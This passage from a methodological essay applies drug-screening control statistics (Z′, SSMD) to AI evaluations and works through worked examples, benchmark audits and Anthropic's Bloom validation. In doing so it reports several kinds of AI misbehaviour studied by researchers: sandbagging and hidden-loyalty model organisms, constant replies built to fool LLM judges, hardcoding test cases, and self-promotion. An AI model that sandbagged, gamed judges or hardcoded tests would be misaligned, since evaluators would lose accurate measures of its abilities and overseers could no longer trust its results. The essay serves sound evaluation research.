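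In Bar and Zweifach's results with equal spreads, the share of strong compounds found rises steadily from 77% at a Z′ of 0.4 to 84% at 0.5 and 92% at 0.6, with no special change at 0.5. A better threshold would be based on the weakest effect worth finding and the cost of retesting false hits. If only effects close to that of the positive control matter and retesting is cheap, a Z′ of 0.2 or 0.3 can be good enough. If half-strength effects matter, a laboratory with a Z′ of 0.3 could raise it to about 0.5 by measuring every substance twice, which would take twice as many wells.

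## Using screening criteria on AI evaluations

Z′ and SSMD both depend on the spread between wells, so using them on an AI evaluation requires deciding what corresponds to a well.

### From the plate to the evaluation

| In the screen | In the evaluation |
|---|---|
| Assay | The items, instructions, harness and grader together |
| Test substance | The model under evaluation |
| Well | One run, which gives one score |
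| Plate | A batch of runs under the same conditions |
| Replicate wells | Repeated runs of one model, or runs of several similar models |
| Positive control | A model, person or stored solution known to have the capability |
| Negative control | A model or program known to lack it |

The counterpart to a well is a model's whole score, because evaluators judge a model by that score, as a laboratory judges a substance by the reading of its well. The criteria are also useless for single questions, because right-or-wrong answers vary so much. For models A and B, which score 70% and 80%, single answers give a Z′ of about −25 and an SSMD of 0.16. To reach a Z′ of 0.5 with equal spreads, the positive control would have to get 99.3% of questions right and the negative control only 0.7%.

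The equivalent of putting controls on every plate is to rerun the control models whenever the harness, the grader or the model provider changes, because an old control score cannot reveal a fault that appeared after it was measured.

### What others have tried

Miller encourages evaluators to borrow statistical methods from other experimental sciences, but searches up to October 2026 found no AI benchmark that uses Z′ or SSMD as its pass rule.

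The closest measure to Z′ is the signal-to-noise ratio in *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025). Signal is the largest gap between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few training checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores. If the best and worst models served as controls, both had this standard deviation, and the two averages were similar, Z′ would be roughly 1 − 6/ratio. A ratio of 12 would then correspond to a Z′ of 0.5.

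They tested whether the ratio predicts how useful a benchmark is to developers, who often compare training data on small models before paying for a large one. They trained models on 25 collections of text and checked how often pairs of small models ranked in the same order as the corresponding pairs with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Across benchmarks, this share had a correlation of 0.79 with the ratio, but only a low one with signal or noise alone. This is good evidence for dividing signal by noise. However, the method has no pass mark. It also has no control model whose ability is known independently, so a benchmark that consistently measured the wrong skill could still get a high ratio.

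*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* divides each shift between English and Spanish by the spread between runs, which is in effect an SSMD, though the paper doesn't use the name. The four shifts that held up when the researchers resampled the questions had ratios between 2.7 and 4.4. One of the three quality measures in *Benchmark2* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether different benchmarks rank models consistently. That check would not catch a fault that the benchmarks share.

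*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) applies the logic of controls without using either formula. Every language model tested failed the study's criteria for resembling brain activity. A test too insensitive to detect anything could have produced the same result, but this one gave positive results when the researchers compared brains with each other and when they planted artificial signals. The test could therefore detect at least those kinds of structure, so the failures count as evidence about the models.

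#### A verdict only after the controls pass

In *The Coin Economy*, Childs (2026) requires controls before accepting any verdict. The essay is one person's report of his own practice and results. LessWrong's automated filter rejected it under the site's rule against text written with a language model's help. The "coins" in the title are units of verified capability gain that his research system earns.

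Childs built a grader to measure whether what the system learned from one set of data helped it predict another. The grader showed no transfer, and he believed that result for about two weeks. Then he noticed that the score for one target was 1.64 whether the source data were related to it, unrelated or shuffled. After he rebuilt the grader, it recovered about 98% of the achievable performance on two air pollutants that disperse in the same way.

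He now accepts a grader's verdicts only if it meets these conditions:

- It detects positive controls chosen in advance, at a substantial fraction of the best achievable score.
- It gives low scores to negative controls and to shuffled data.
- Its score changes when the source changes.
- It fits nothing on the data held back for testing.
- The smallest effect it can detect is smaller than the smallest effect worth acting on.

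If a grader fails any of these, Childs records a negative result as "unknown" instead of "no capability". This rule could become an excuse for dismissing every unwelcome result. Childs responds that a negative result from a grader that has passed is stronger evidence than an ordinary one, and that a version log would expose anyone who deliberately left a grader unvalidated. When he retested old rejections with an improved grader, he found no missed transfers but reclassified about a quarter of the cases as "unknown".

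This evidence all comes from physical measurements such as pollution, soil moisture and waves. Childs only proposes using the conditions on language models. He suggests adding questions the model is known to solve to every run, swapping in a different model to see whether the score changes, and retesting old failures when the harness improves. He is about 85% confident that most serious evaluation teams should adopt the first two, and about 65% confident that the full set is worthwhile for most of them. The conditions also set no numerical threshold, so evaluators must judge for themselves what counts as "substantial".

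### Models A and B as controls

Suppose B is the positive control and A the negative one, and each replicate is a run on a fresh set of 200 questions from the same pool. The standard errors of 2.83 and 3.24 points then predict the spread between replicates, and

Z′ = 1 − 3(2.83 + 3.24)/10 = −0.82

SSMD = 10/√(2.83² + 3.24²) = 2.3.

This Z′ is unacceptable by the usual standards for a screen, and the SSMD is too low for a strong control, yet the paired significance test gave p = 0.001. These results are compatible because the significance test checks only whether B's average lead is larger than chance would explain. An SSMD of 2.3 means that a random run of B would beat a random run of A about 99% of the time, but an acceptable Z′ also requires a wide gap between nearly all of B's runs and nearly all of A's.

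The results depend heavily on the length of the test. For two models with accuracies p_A and p_B on n questions,

Z′ = 1 − 3{√[p_A(1 − p_A)] + √[p_B(1 − p_B)]} / (√n × |p_B − p_A|).

With the gap fixed at ten points, this gives:

| Questions | Z′ | SSMD, unpaired | SSMD, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | −1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 200 | −0.82 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 660 | 0 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| 2,650 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 11.8 |
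| 10,600 | 0.75 | 16.9 | 23.6 |

In an unpaired comparison, a ten-point gap becomes significant at the 5% level with about 140 questions, but reaching a Z′ of 0.5 takes about 2,650.

The longer test is more likely to detect a smaller improvement over A. A model halfway between A and B would have a true accuracy of 75%. If the threshold is three standard deviations above A's score, this model would exceed it only about 6% of the time on 200 questions, but more than 99% of the time on 2,650 questions.

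#### Buying a pass with more questions

An evaluator can therefore make a test pass by adding questions, even when the difference between the controls is trivial. Control models with true accuracies of 70% and 71% would reach a Z′ of 0.5 with about 300,000 questions. The result also applies only to a test of that length, so someone who later runs a 200-question subset cannot rely on it.

SSMD loses its main advantage when it is computed from whole-test scores. Zhang recommends SSMD-based measures for screens because, unlike the results of significance tests, they settle at a fixed value as the sample grows. That holds when the standard deviation describes single wells. The standard deviation of a whole-test score shrinks as the test gets longer, so SSMD keeps growing. For A and B, the unpaired SSMD of 2.3 and the paired SSMD of 3.2 are the z-scores from the corresponding significance tests.

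Z-scores grow with test length, which is sometimes useful. Wang recommends them for combining results from several evaluations, because a plain average would give a noisy test of about 100 questions the same weight as one of about 10,000. But even a small gap can produce a large z-score on a long test, so a pass rule for evaluations also needs a minimum gap in percentage points.

More questions do not remove every kind of error. A language model that grades answers may favour one system over another, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only additional judges reduce this error. If changing the judge shifted each model's score with a standard deviation of 2 points, Z′ for a 10-point gap could never exceed −0.2, however long the test. But an evaluator who used the same judge for every replicate would not see this spread, and the calculated Z′ would keep rising towards 1 as questions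 were added.

#### Pairing

Z′ uses the standard deviation of each control separately, so it ignores that A and B miss many of the same questions. SSMD can account for this overlap through its covariance term, which raises SSMD from 2.3 to 3.2. Under a laboratory's minimum of 3, these results would pass only with pairing. If B had correctly answered every question that A did plus 20 more, the paired SSMD would be 4.7, but Z′ would still be −0.82.

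Pairing scores by question is right for judging whether model B beats model A when both answer the same questions. It is misleading if the evaluator plans to compare a future model's score on new questions with a threshold set today, because the new questions may be harder or easier than the ones used to set the threshold.

#### Scores at the floor

A negative control that scores zero on every run has a standard deviation of zero, so it adds nothing to the spread that lowers Z′. Z′ can therefore be high even when the positive control, the supposedly capable model, gets most questions wrong. If the negative control gets none of 200 questions right and the positive control gets 15% right, Z′ is about 0.5, which a screening laboratory would call excellent.

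The zero may also be partly luck. Zero right answers out of 200 is compatible, at the one-sided 95% level, with a true accuracy of 1.5%, and at that accuracy Z′ would be only about 0.25. A model can also score zero because it refuses the task or formats its answers wrongly, and then the score is not evidence that it lacks the capability. Scores stuck at 100% reduce the spread just as scores stuck at zero do.

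### Choosing the replicate

So far, each replicate has been a run on new questions, but replicates can be defined in other ways. The gap in this table is always ten points. The standard deviations are assumed for illustration, except those for new questions.

| Replicates | Standard deviation of each control | Z′ | SSMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs on the same 200 questions | 2 points | −0.2 | 3.5 |
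| Runs on fresh sets of 200 questions | 3.2 and 2.8 points | −0.82 | 2.3 |
| Copies trained from different seeds | 4 points | −1.4 | 1.8 |
| Different models in each control group | 5 points | −2.0 | 1.4 |

Repeated runs on the same questions give the highest Z′ because the choice of questions adds no spread. Averaging six such runs for each model would raise Z′ from −0.2 to about 0.5 without new questions. This is legitimate only if the evaluator will use the same questions and average six runs for every model.

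Z′ can change a lot depending on what counts as a replicate. If two models scored ten points apart and each varied as much as DeepSWE-preview did on SWE-bench Verified, Z′ would be 0.4 with repeated runs as replicates and −0.26 with fresh tasks.

To show that a test separates capable models from incapable ones in general, evaluators need several different models in each group. The spread of scores within each group then includes real differences in ability, which adding questions cannot reduce. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 5 points within each group, Z′ for a ten-point gap between the group means could not rise above −2. Laboratories rarely have this problem, because the wells for a given control usually all contain the same substance.

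For right-or-wrong answers, one run of each model is enough to predict the spread on fresh questions but not the spread between repeated runs, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* used three runs.

### Possible controls

| Control | Type | Fault that a wrong result points to |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Negative | Questions that are too easy to guess |
| Model that always gives the same output | Negative | A lopsided answer key, or a grader that ignores content |
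| Agent that does nothing | Negative | Tasks that pass without any work |
| Model that sees the answer options but not the question | Negative | Clues in the options, or leaked answers |
| Script without a language model | Negative | A harness that does the work |
| Stored reference solution | Positive | A broken task or grader |
| Known stronger model | Positive | A harness fault, or questions that do not reward the capability |
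| Human experts | Positive | Unclear tasks or wrong answer keys |
| Model organism | Positive | A test that cannot detect the property |

Whether a test passes can depend on the choice of negative control. If the 200 questions each have four options, random guessing scores 25% on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. With guessing as the negative control and A as the positive control, Z′ is 0.58 and the test passes. It fails when A is the negative control. A test that can separate a competent model from random guessing may still be unable to rank two competent models.

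#### Negative controls

Some negative controls take very little effort to run. R-Judge, for example, uses F1 to score how well models classify records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. If half the records were unsafe, a model that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record and be right half the time, for an F1 of 0.67. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) uses a constant baseline like this to show that F1 alone does not establish that a model recognises both safe and unsafe behaviour.

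Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service test, while an agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35%. The do-nothing agent passed because some requests were impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes, and the correct outcome for these was an unchanged database. The same agent passed 6% of the retail tasks.

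Z′ uses the absolute gap between the controls, so it would not show that these two scores are in the wrong order, and with enough tasks the benchmark could even pass. SSMD would show the wrong order because it would be negative. Subtracting 38 points from every score would not fix the benchmark, because a real agent may mishandle some of the impossible requests.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found a worse case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, which tests whether agents can collect and clean trade records from an unreliable data service. Two leading models each averaged 97.5 out of 100, but a script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness handled the important decisions, such as when to retry a failed request, and the grader mostly checked the submission's format and the agent's own account of its work. An empty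 submission received 65% of the marks, and invented records scored as high as correct ones.

The researchers then made the models take the decisions and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Scores for eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974. Neither change was enough by itself. The seven models compared under the old harness submitted identical data, so even a correct grader gave them equal scores.

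Swapping the model, as Childs proposes, would have revealed this fault, but a Z′ threshold might not have. The script and the leading models were only 0.7 points apart, but Z′ would still exceed 0.5 if their standard deviations added up to less than 0.12 points, which is possible when a harness does the same thing on every run. The repaired test has a floor problem. Two models scored zero, and the researchers warn that such a score can reflect poor decisions or just a failure to copy out the cleaned records.

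A negative control shows only that one kind of incapable entrant scores low. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested "null models", which give the same reply to every instruction, on benchmarks where GPT-4 acted as judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, plain constant replies won less than 1% of comparisons with a reference model, so an evaluator who stopped there would have seen a working test. But constant replies designed to mislead the judge did better than the best real models whose results the benchmark's maintainers had verified:

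| Benchmark | Designed null model | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

These results show that a plain control is inadequate when entrants have a reason to cheat. Newer models have since replaced the judge that was tested, so the results do not show that current judges have the same weakness.

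#### Positive controls

A test that gives every model a low score passes every negative control, so it needs positive controls too. Childs cites an overly strict answer parser that reported zero accuracy, while a corrected parser scored about three quarters of the same answers as right. A stored reference solution can catch some of these faults, but it may already be in the exact format the grader requires. Running a model on questions it is known to solve tests the whole path from prompt to score.

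A known stronger model is convenient, but the evidence that it is stronger has to come from outside the test being validated. It would be circular to call B more capable because it beat A on these 200 questions and then use that gap to validate the questions. If B had seen 30 of them in training, Z′ would be higher even though the test would be a worse measure of capability. Results from unrelated tests help, as long as leaked questions or a shared grader have not inflated those results too.

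Using human experts avoids this circularity because there is usually independent evidence of their ability, such as years of work in the field. But experts are expensive, so samples are small. Experts also differ from one another, and we can't measure that variation by testing one expert repeatedly. A low human score may only mean that the experts had too little time or unfamiliar tools.

The audit by Zhu and colleagues suggests that published benchmarks include controls for missed capabilities more often than controls for inflated scores. Six of the ten benchmarks reported human results, and six had solutions that could serve as positive controls, but only GAIA reported the result of a trivial entrant, a search engine. This is nearly the opposite of what Childs argues, which is that evaluators watch for inflated scores and neglect missed capabilities.

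### Model organisms as positive controls

A model organism is a model that researchers train or prompt to show a known property, such as a hidden loyalty or a habit of deliberately scoring below its real ability (sandbagging). Because the researchers put the property there, they do not need another test to establish it. The model before this training is a natural negative control.

Critics object that model organisms are unnaturally easy to detect. Training a behaviour into a model can damage it in other ways. Several public organisms kept most of their general knowledge but followed instructions less well than the original models and had less consistent preferences. Some also repeat their training material unprompted. In one group of organisms, 15% of more than 18,000 sampled outputs mentioned a fictional model or company from the training documents. A test that catches such an organism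 may be detecting the damage or the leaked text, and both may be absent from a model that acquired the same property in ordinary training.

Some builders of model organisms consider the evidence of serious damage weak and think most organisms are about as good at ordinary assistance as before. They also blame some failures on particular shortcuts. For example, some organisms were trained on examples without the reasoning text the original model normally writes, which probably explains why their reasoning later broke down. These builders see an exaggerated trait as a drawback when auditors are practising finding hidden traits, but as a much smaller problem in research on how training changes a model's character.

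Critics and builders of model organisms agree that more natural ones would help. One proposal is to imitate the training developers actually use, and another is to start the model's answer with a statement of the desired motive and let the behaviour follow from it. It isn't clear that such gentle methods can produce the severe behaviours auditors most want to detect.

If a test misses a model organism that is easy to detect, it would probably miss a subtler case too. Detecting that organism is much weaker evidence about the test, just as detecting a poison that kills every cell is weak evidence that an assay can detect mild drugs. Evaluators could build organisms that show the property to different degrees and use the weaker ones as intermediate controls. They could also train another copy of the original model in the same way on unrelated material. If the test flags that copy too, it is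 detecting the training rather than the property.

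## What happens when the negative control is not clean

Comparing a model organism with the original model is informative only if the original lacks the property, and the same is true of any negative control. A negative control is clean if none of its replicates has the property, and impure if it has the property partially or in some replicates. Ideally, it also resembles the positive control in every other respect, so that nothing else can explain the gap between them. Drug-screening laboratories can usually arrange this. In the snake venom assay, the negative control wells held the solvent without the drug, but nobody can remove a single capability from a language model that precisely.

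### Why clean controls are rare

A model can learn much of a skill from the rest of its training data, so withholding the relevant examples may not produce a clean negative control. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained a chess model that read games containing checks but got no training signal from the replies to them. When in check, it put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal only if the king were safe, compared with 2% for an ordinary model. But in positions with two or more legal replies, the legal move it ranked highest was the one the player had made 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model and 30% by chance. An evaluator who looked only at the ranking of legal moves would therefore see almost no gap between the two models, even though counting illegal moves would show a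 large one.

Models that had never seen a check ranked the legal replies nearly as well as ordinary models did. The larger ones were also better at identifying legal moves. One test presented the same two moves on a pair of boards, with a different move legal on each board. A model with 9.7 million parameters preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% of pairs, and one with 163 million did so in 78%. If this holds for other skills, controls made by withholding data will become less clean as models improve.

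A model can also score near zero on a skill it is close to learning. One model wrote molecules as strings of text and had no training signal for closing rings of atoms. It gave the correct closing symbol a probability of 0.04%. Two training steps after the signal returned, that probability had risen to 36%.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing a clean control for a large language model. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data that excluded documents related to biological weapons. These filtered models had the same architecture as an unfiltered one and were trained on the same amount of text, so they differed from it in little besides the missing documents. On questions that showed the model one answer at a time, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

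Even the filtered models could have looked contaminated on a worse test. The original multiple-choice questions had four options, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The unfiltered model, which would serve as the positive control, was trained only until it reached 50%, so a rule that uses no biology could come within four points of it. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also found that training the filtered models on deliberately false biology often raised their scores, and they suspect this training helped the models exploit such shortcuts. The filtered models also did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they would not be clean controls in an evaluation that allowed web search.

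They still had little knowledge of the withheld topic after 305 million tokens of further training on it, whereas the smaller models quickly regained their skills. The further training may have been too short, since 305 million tokens is only 0.06% of the 550 billion used in the original training. Marosi and Antal cite an earlier study in which restoring filtered medical knowledge took somewhat less than 0.2%, which would be up to 1.1 billion tokens here.

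Few evaluators can afford to train a large model from scratch just as a negative control, so most would use an older or smaller model. Such a model differs from the positive control in many ways. It may follow instructions less reliably, use tools badly or lose track of long tasks, and any of these could lower its score on a chemistry test. It may also have much of the capability being tested. If the running example's questions have four options each, model A scores 45 points above guessing and model B scores 55 points above. Using A as the negative control would then treat a model with about four fifths of B's advantage over guessing as if it had none.

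Another option that takes little compute is to train a capable model to stop showing the capability, which researchers call machine unlearning. *Position* (2026), which criticises loose use of this term, argues that lower scores after such training mostly reflect control over the model's outputs. It recommends judging an unlearned model by how closely it matches a reference model trained without the data. The experiments of O'Brien and colleagues support the distinction. A safeguard applied after training lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did, but further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid it, while leaving the filtered models' scores unchanged.

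### Three impure controls compared

The effect of an impure negative control, and whether anyone would notice it, depends on the kind of impurity. Suppose the positive control averages 10 on a test and a clean negative control averages 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Z′ is then 1 − 3(0.5 + 0.5)/10 = 0.70, and SSMD is 10/√(0.25 + 0.25) = 14.1. The table shows how three faults in the negative control change these figures.

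| Negative control | Gap | Its standard deviation | Z′ | SSMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 14.1 |
| One replicate in ten has the full capability | 9 | 3.04 | −0.18 | 2.9 |
| Every replicate has a tenth of the capability | 9 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 12.7 |
| Every replicate is capable but refuses or sandbags | 10 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 14.1 |

#### One capable replicate in ten

A negative control made up of supposedly weak models is not clean if one of them is stronger than expected. A single model is also not a clean control if it finds the answers online in one run out of ten. Control groups of people can have the same problem.

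Let ε be the share of negative replicates that have the capability, Δ the true gap between capable and incapable replicates, and σ the standard deviation within each kind. If incapable replicates average μn, the mean of the mixed group is

(1 − ε)μn + ε(μn + Δ) = μn + εΔ.

The gap to the positive control therefore shrinks to (1 − ε)Δ, or 9.

The variance of the mixed group has two parts. Readings still vary by σ² around the average for their own kind. The two averages also lie apart, with the incapable replicates εΔ below the overall mean and the capable ones (1 − ε)Δ above it. Squaring these distances and weighting them by the share of each kind gives

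(1 − ε)(εΔ)² + ε[(1 − ε)Δ]² = ε(1 − ε)Δ².

The total variance is

σ² + ε(1 − ε)Δ² = 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9.25,

so the standard deviation is 3.04, six times what it was. Z′ falls to 1 − 3(0.5 + 3.04)/9 = −0.18, and SSMD falls to 9/√(0.25 + 9.25) = 2.9.

Better measurement can't repair this. If the test had no noise at all, σ would be zero and

Z′ = 1 − 3√[ε/(1 − ε)],

which is exactly 0 when ε is 0.1. For a Z′ of 0.5, even a perfect test needs fewer than about one capable replicate in 37. With the noise in this example, one in a hundred is enough to lower Z′ from 0.70 to 0.51.

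A laboratory would usually reject an assay with a Z′ below 0, but this test measured every replicate correctly, and the mistake was labelling one of them incapable. A very noisy test could produce the same Z′, so an evaluator has to look at the individual readings. Nine readings near 0 and one near 10 suggest a mislabelled replicate, while readings scattered across the whole range suggest noise.

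The usual conversion from SSMD to AUROC also fails, because it assumes normal distributions. It would give an AUROC of 0.998 for an SSMD of 2.9, but the actual AUROC is 0.95, because a positive replicate scores higher than the nine incapable replicates almost every time but higher than the capable one only half the time. A significance test would not reveal the problem either, because with ten replicates of each control, the gap of 9 would still be about nine standard errors.

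Z′ can drop only if the sample includes a capable replicate. If one in ten replicates is capable in the long run, a sample of three will include no capable replicates 73% of the time, and a sample of sixteen will include none 19% of the time.

Two common ways of cleaning up data can also hide the fault. One is to use the robust versions of SSMD and Z′, which would be about 13 and 0.68 here, close to the values for a clean control. *ZNStress*, the zebrafish screen, relies on the median's resistance to outliers. It treats most test compounds on a plate as inactive and compares each one with them, so a few active ones should not shift the reference. That makes sense when the aim is to find active compounds, but an evaluator checking whether the control is clean needs to see the outliers in it.

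Averaging can also raise Z′. If the evaluator averages 16 replicates at a time and treats each average as one reading, the standard deviations shrink to a quarter of their size and Z′ rises from −0.18 to 0.70. The gap is still 9 instead of 10, but the evaluator can no longer tell from Z′ that there is a problem.

#### A tenth of the capability in every replicate

When every negative replicate has a tenth of the capability, their readings all rise by the same amount. The gap again falls to 9, but the standard deviation stays at 0.5, so Z′ is 1 − 3/9 = 0.67 and the test passes easily.

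If every negative replicate has a share k of the capability, the formula in this example becomes

Z′ = 1 − 0.3/(1 − k).

Z′ stays at or above 0.5 until k exceeds 0.4. An evaluation whose negative control has 40% of the capability would therefore still count as excellent by the usual standard, although the measured gap would be 6 instead of 10.

The shift also affects judgments about other models. If the evaluator sets the threshold three standard deviations above the negative control, the threshold is 1.5 with a clean control and 2.5 with the impure one. A model with a fifth of the capability scores 2 on average, so it would exceed the lower threshold 84% of the time but the higher one only 16%. If the evaluator instead places models on a scale from the negative control to the positive one, this model would appear to have 11% of the capability rather than 20%. In a test for dangerous capabilities,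 both errors make a model look safer than it is.

An evaluator cannot detect the shift from the scores of these two controls alone, because a test with a clean negative control and a weaker positive control would give the same gap and spread. The evaluator needs outside evidence of how a model with no capability would score, such as the expected score from guessing.

#### A control that can but won't

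If the negative control has the capability but refuses every task, it may score just like an incapable model. In that case, Z′ is still 0.70 and SSMD is still 14.1, as with a clean control, but the test has only separated a willing model from an unwilling one. We still don't know whether it can separate a capable model from an incapable one. The same is true if the control sandbags.

Partial refusal can look like either of the other faults. A control that refuses nine runs in ten and succeeds in the tenth produces the same wide spread as a group with one capable member. A control that refuses about nine tenths of the items in every run produces a low but steady score, much like a model with a tenth of the capability. Positive controls also refuse, and if the positive control refused one run in ten and scored zero on it, Z′ would again be −0.18, by symmetry.

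### Refusals and sandbagging as false negatives

A false negative is a negative result for a case that has the property. Refusals produce false negatives whenever the grader marks them as wrong answers and the evaluator reads the score as a measure of ability. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), a comparison of methods for testing how persuasive models are, reports that the field has no common way of handling refusals. It scores a refused attempt as zero, so its scores reflect the performance users would see. Excluding refusals would instead measure how the model performs when it complies. The study also repeats its analysis without refused or empty attempts to check whether refusals explain how the methods group together.

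In the running example, this choice could either erase the gap between the models or widen it. Suppose that 20 of model A's 60 wrong answers were refusals, and that B answered all 20 of those questions correctly. Without those questions, both models score 140 out of 180 and the ten-point gap disappears, although the paired test on all 200 questions gave p = 0.001. If B had instead missed all 20, leaving them out would widen the gap to 11 points.

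Leaving refusals out can also mislead. A model may refuse mostly the hardest or most dangerous questions, and its score on the rest is then weak evidence about the ones that matter. Differences in the refusals themselves also disappear. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) makes this point about tests for social bias, where a model could refuse requests about one group more often than requests about another. A test that filters out refusals before scoring cannot detect that difference. The paper's refusal data come from one small model, and it cautions that refusals to prompts about North Korea may have more to do with sanctions than with bias. But the argument about filtering applies to any model that sometimes refuses. Reporting the refusal rate next to both versions of the score avoids most of these problems.

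Sandbagging is harder to handle because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an ordinary one, so the evaluator cannot count the cases. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) found that extra training meant to reveal hidden ability sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a higher score after such training does not prove that a model was holding back.

### The Bloom validation

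Anthropic's tests of its evaluation tool Bloom, released in December 2025, include a real example of an impure negative control. Bloom measures behaviour rather than capability, for example how often a model flatters its users. A researcher describes the behaviour, and AI agents write scenarios that might bring it out and play them through with the model under test (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*). A judge model scores each conversation for how strongly the behaviour appeared. The main result is the "elicitation rate", the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to check whether an answer is objectively correct, because the judge may not be able to tell.

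They checked the tool on ten "quirks", such as flattery and excessive deference to users. For each quirk, they used a system prompt to make a Claude model behave that way. This model organism was the positive control, and the same model without the prompt was the negative control. They normally used Claude Sonnet 4, but to avoid impure controls, they switched to Sonnet 3.7 for quirks they already knew Sonnet 4 had.

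The evaluation ran three suites of 50 conversations on each version of the model, with and without example transcripts to guide the tool, for a total of 600 conversations per quirk. The error bars show the standard deviation across the three suites. Bloom separated the model organism from the baseline for nine of the ten quirks, and the examples made no noticeable difference.

The table gives approximate rates for four quirks from Anthropic's published chart. The Z′ and SSMD columns are rough calculations from those rates. They treat each suite of 50 conversations as one replicate and assume that the conversations are independent.

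| Quirk | Baseline | Model organism | Z′ | SSMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defending inanimate objects | 0% | 70% | 0.72 | 10.8 |
| Deferring to users | 0% | 44% | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| Hardcoding test cases | 39% | 86% | 0.3 | 5.6 |
| Self-promotion | 65% | 57% | −4.2 | −0.8 |

The gap for hardcoding test cases (writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem) is slightly larger than the gap for deferring to users, yet its Z′ is lower. The baseline hardcoded in 39% of conversations, so its score varies between suites and adds spread that a baseline fixed at zero would not. Other baselines also showed the behaviour being tested. In one set of conversations, the judge's summary reported worrying levels of emotional bonding in 40% of the conversations with the unprompted model. Bloom still separated the organisms from their baselines for both quirks because the organisms showed the behaviour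 much more.

When a baseline hardcodes 39% of the time, some conversations show the quirk and others don't, so the impurity is easy to see in individual conversations. It is largely hidden in the suite averages because every replicate of the whole suite shows the quirk to about the same degree.

For self-promotion, the organism scored about eight points lower than the baseline. With 150 conversations per version, the standard error of that difference is about 5.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from 19 points lower to 3 points higher. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, but not with a large lead for the organism. The negative SSMD shows that the controls are in the wrong order. Some laboratories would miss this because they calculate SSMD from the absolute gap, as *Tuning a 96-Well Microtiter Plate Fluorescence-Based Assay to Identify AGE Inhibitors* does.

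The nine successes are somewhat weaker evidence than they look, because the system prompts described the quirks in exactly the same words that the researchers gave to Bloom. The agents that ran and judged the conversations could not see those prompts, but a quirk is easier to detect when the model's prompt and the test share a description than when the model picked up the behaviour in ordinary training.

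### A failed test or a failed control

The self-promotion result could have occurred because the test can't measure self-promotion, because the baseline already promotes itself, or because the system prompt didn't make the organism promote itself more. After reading the transcripts, Gupta and colleagues concluded that the baseline "genuinely exhibits" self-promotion about as often as the organism.

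Both versions scored around 60%, whereas a test that could not detect self-promotion would have given both low scores. A test that flagged self-promotion everywhere would also give both high scores, so the judge's accuracy matters. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand, and the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, including self-promotion, so only a few can show how accurately the judge scores this quirk.

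The scenarios are a more serious worry. The judge's summary describes the baseline as promoting itself "when explicitly prompted", and the organism as doing so when asked to compare itself with human alternatives. If many scenarios directly invited the model to praise itself, most models might have done so. The manual review would then be right that the behaviour occurred, but the test would be poor at separating models that promote themselves unasked from models that don't.

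An earlier Anthropic project explained similar failures differently. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an AI agent that builds such tests. The agent distinguished models with an implanted behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs, and the researchers attributed the failures to a few subtle or rare behaviours. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* lists self-promotion among the subtle ones. If the researchers were right, the test was at fault and the remedy would be to write better scenarios. But a behaviour that appears in about 65% of a baseline's conversations is not rare. If the earlier project's baseline also promoted itself, better scenarios would not have helped and the researchers needed a different baseline.

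Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *AuditBench* that tests of this kind can measure self-promotion. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including self-promotion. An automated pipeline then wrote 50 scenarios for each behaviour and scored the responses. Every trained version showed its behaviour more often than the original model did. This makes a failed control more likely in the Bloom case but doesn't establish it, because the base model was different, training may produce stronger behaviour than a system prompt, and a score of 5 out of 10 was enough to count.

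The most direct way to tell whether the baseline or the test is at fault would be to run the same self-promotion scenarios on a third model that independent evidence shows rarely promotes itself. A low score would show that the test works and that the original baseline was not clean. A high score would suggest a problem with the scenarios or the judge. The people who read the transcripts should not know which model wrote them, since someone who expects the baseline to be at fault may find more self-promotion in its transcripts.

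On the published evidence, a failed control is the more likely explanation. If so, the tenth quirk is not evidence against Bloom, and Bloom succeeded in all nine usable comparisons. But an evaluator who checks the baseline only after a test fails can excuse almost any failure this way. It would be more convincing to set a maximum rate for the baseline before the experiment and replace any baseline that exceeds it, whether or not the test separates the two models.

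## Control groups in trials of people who use AI

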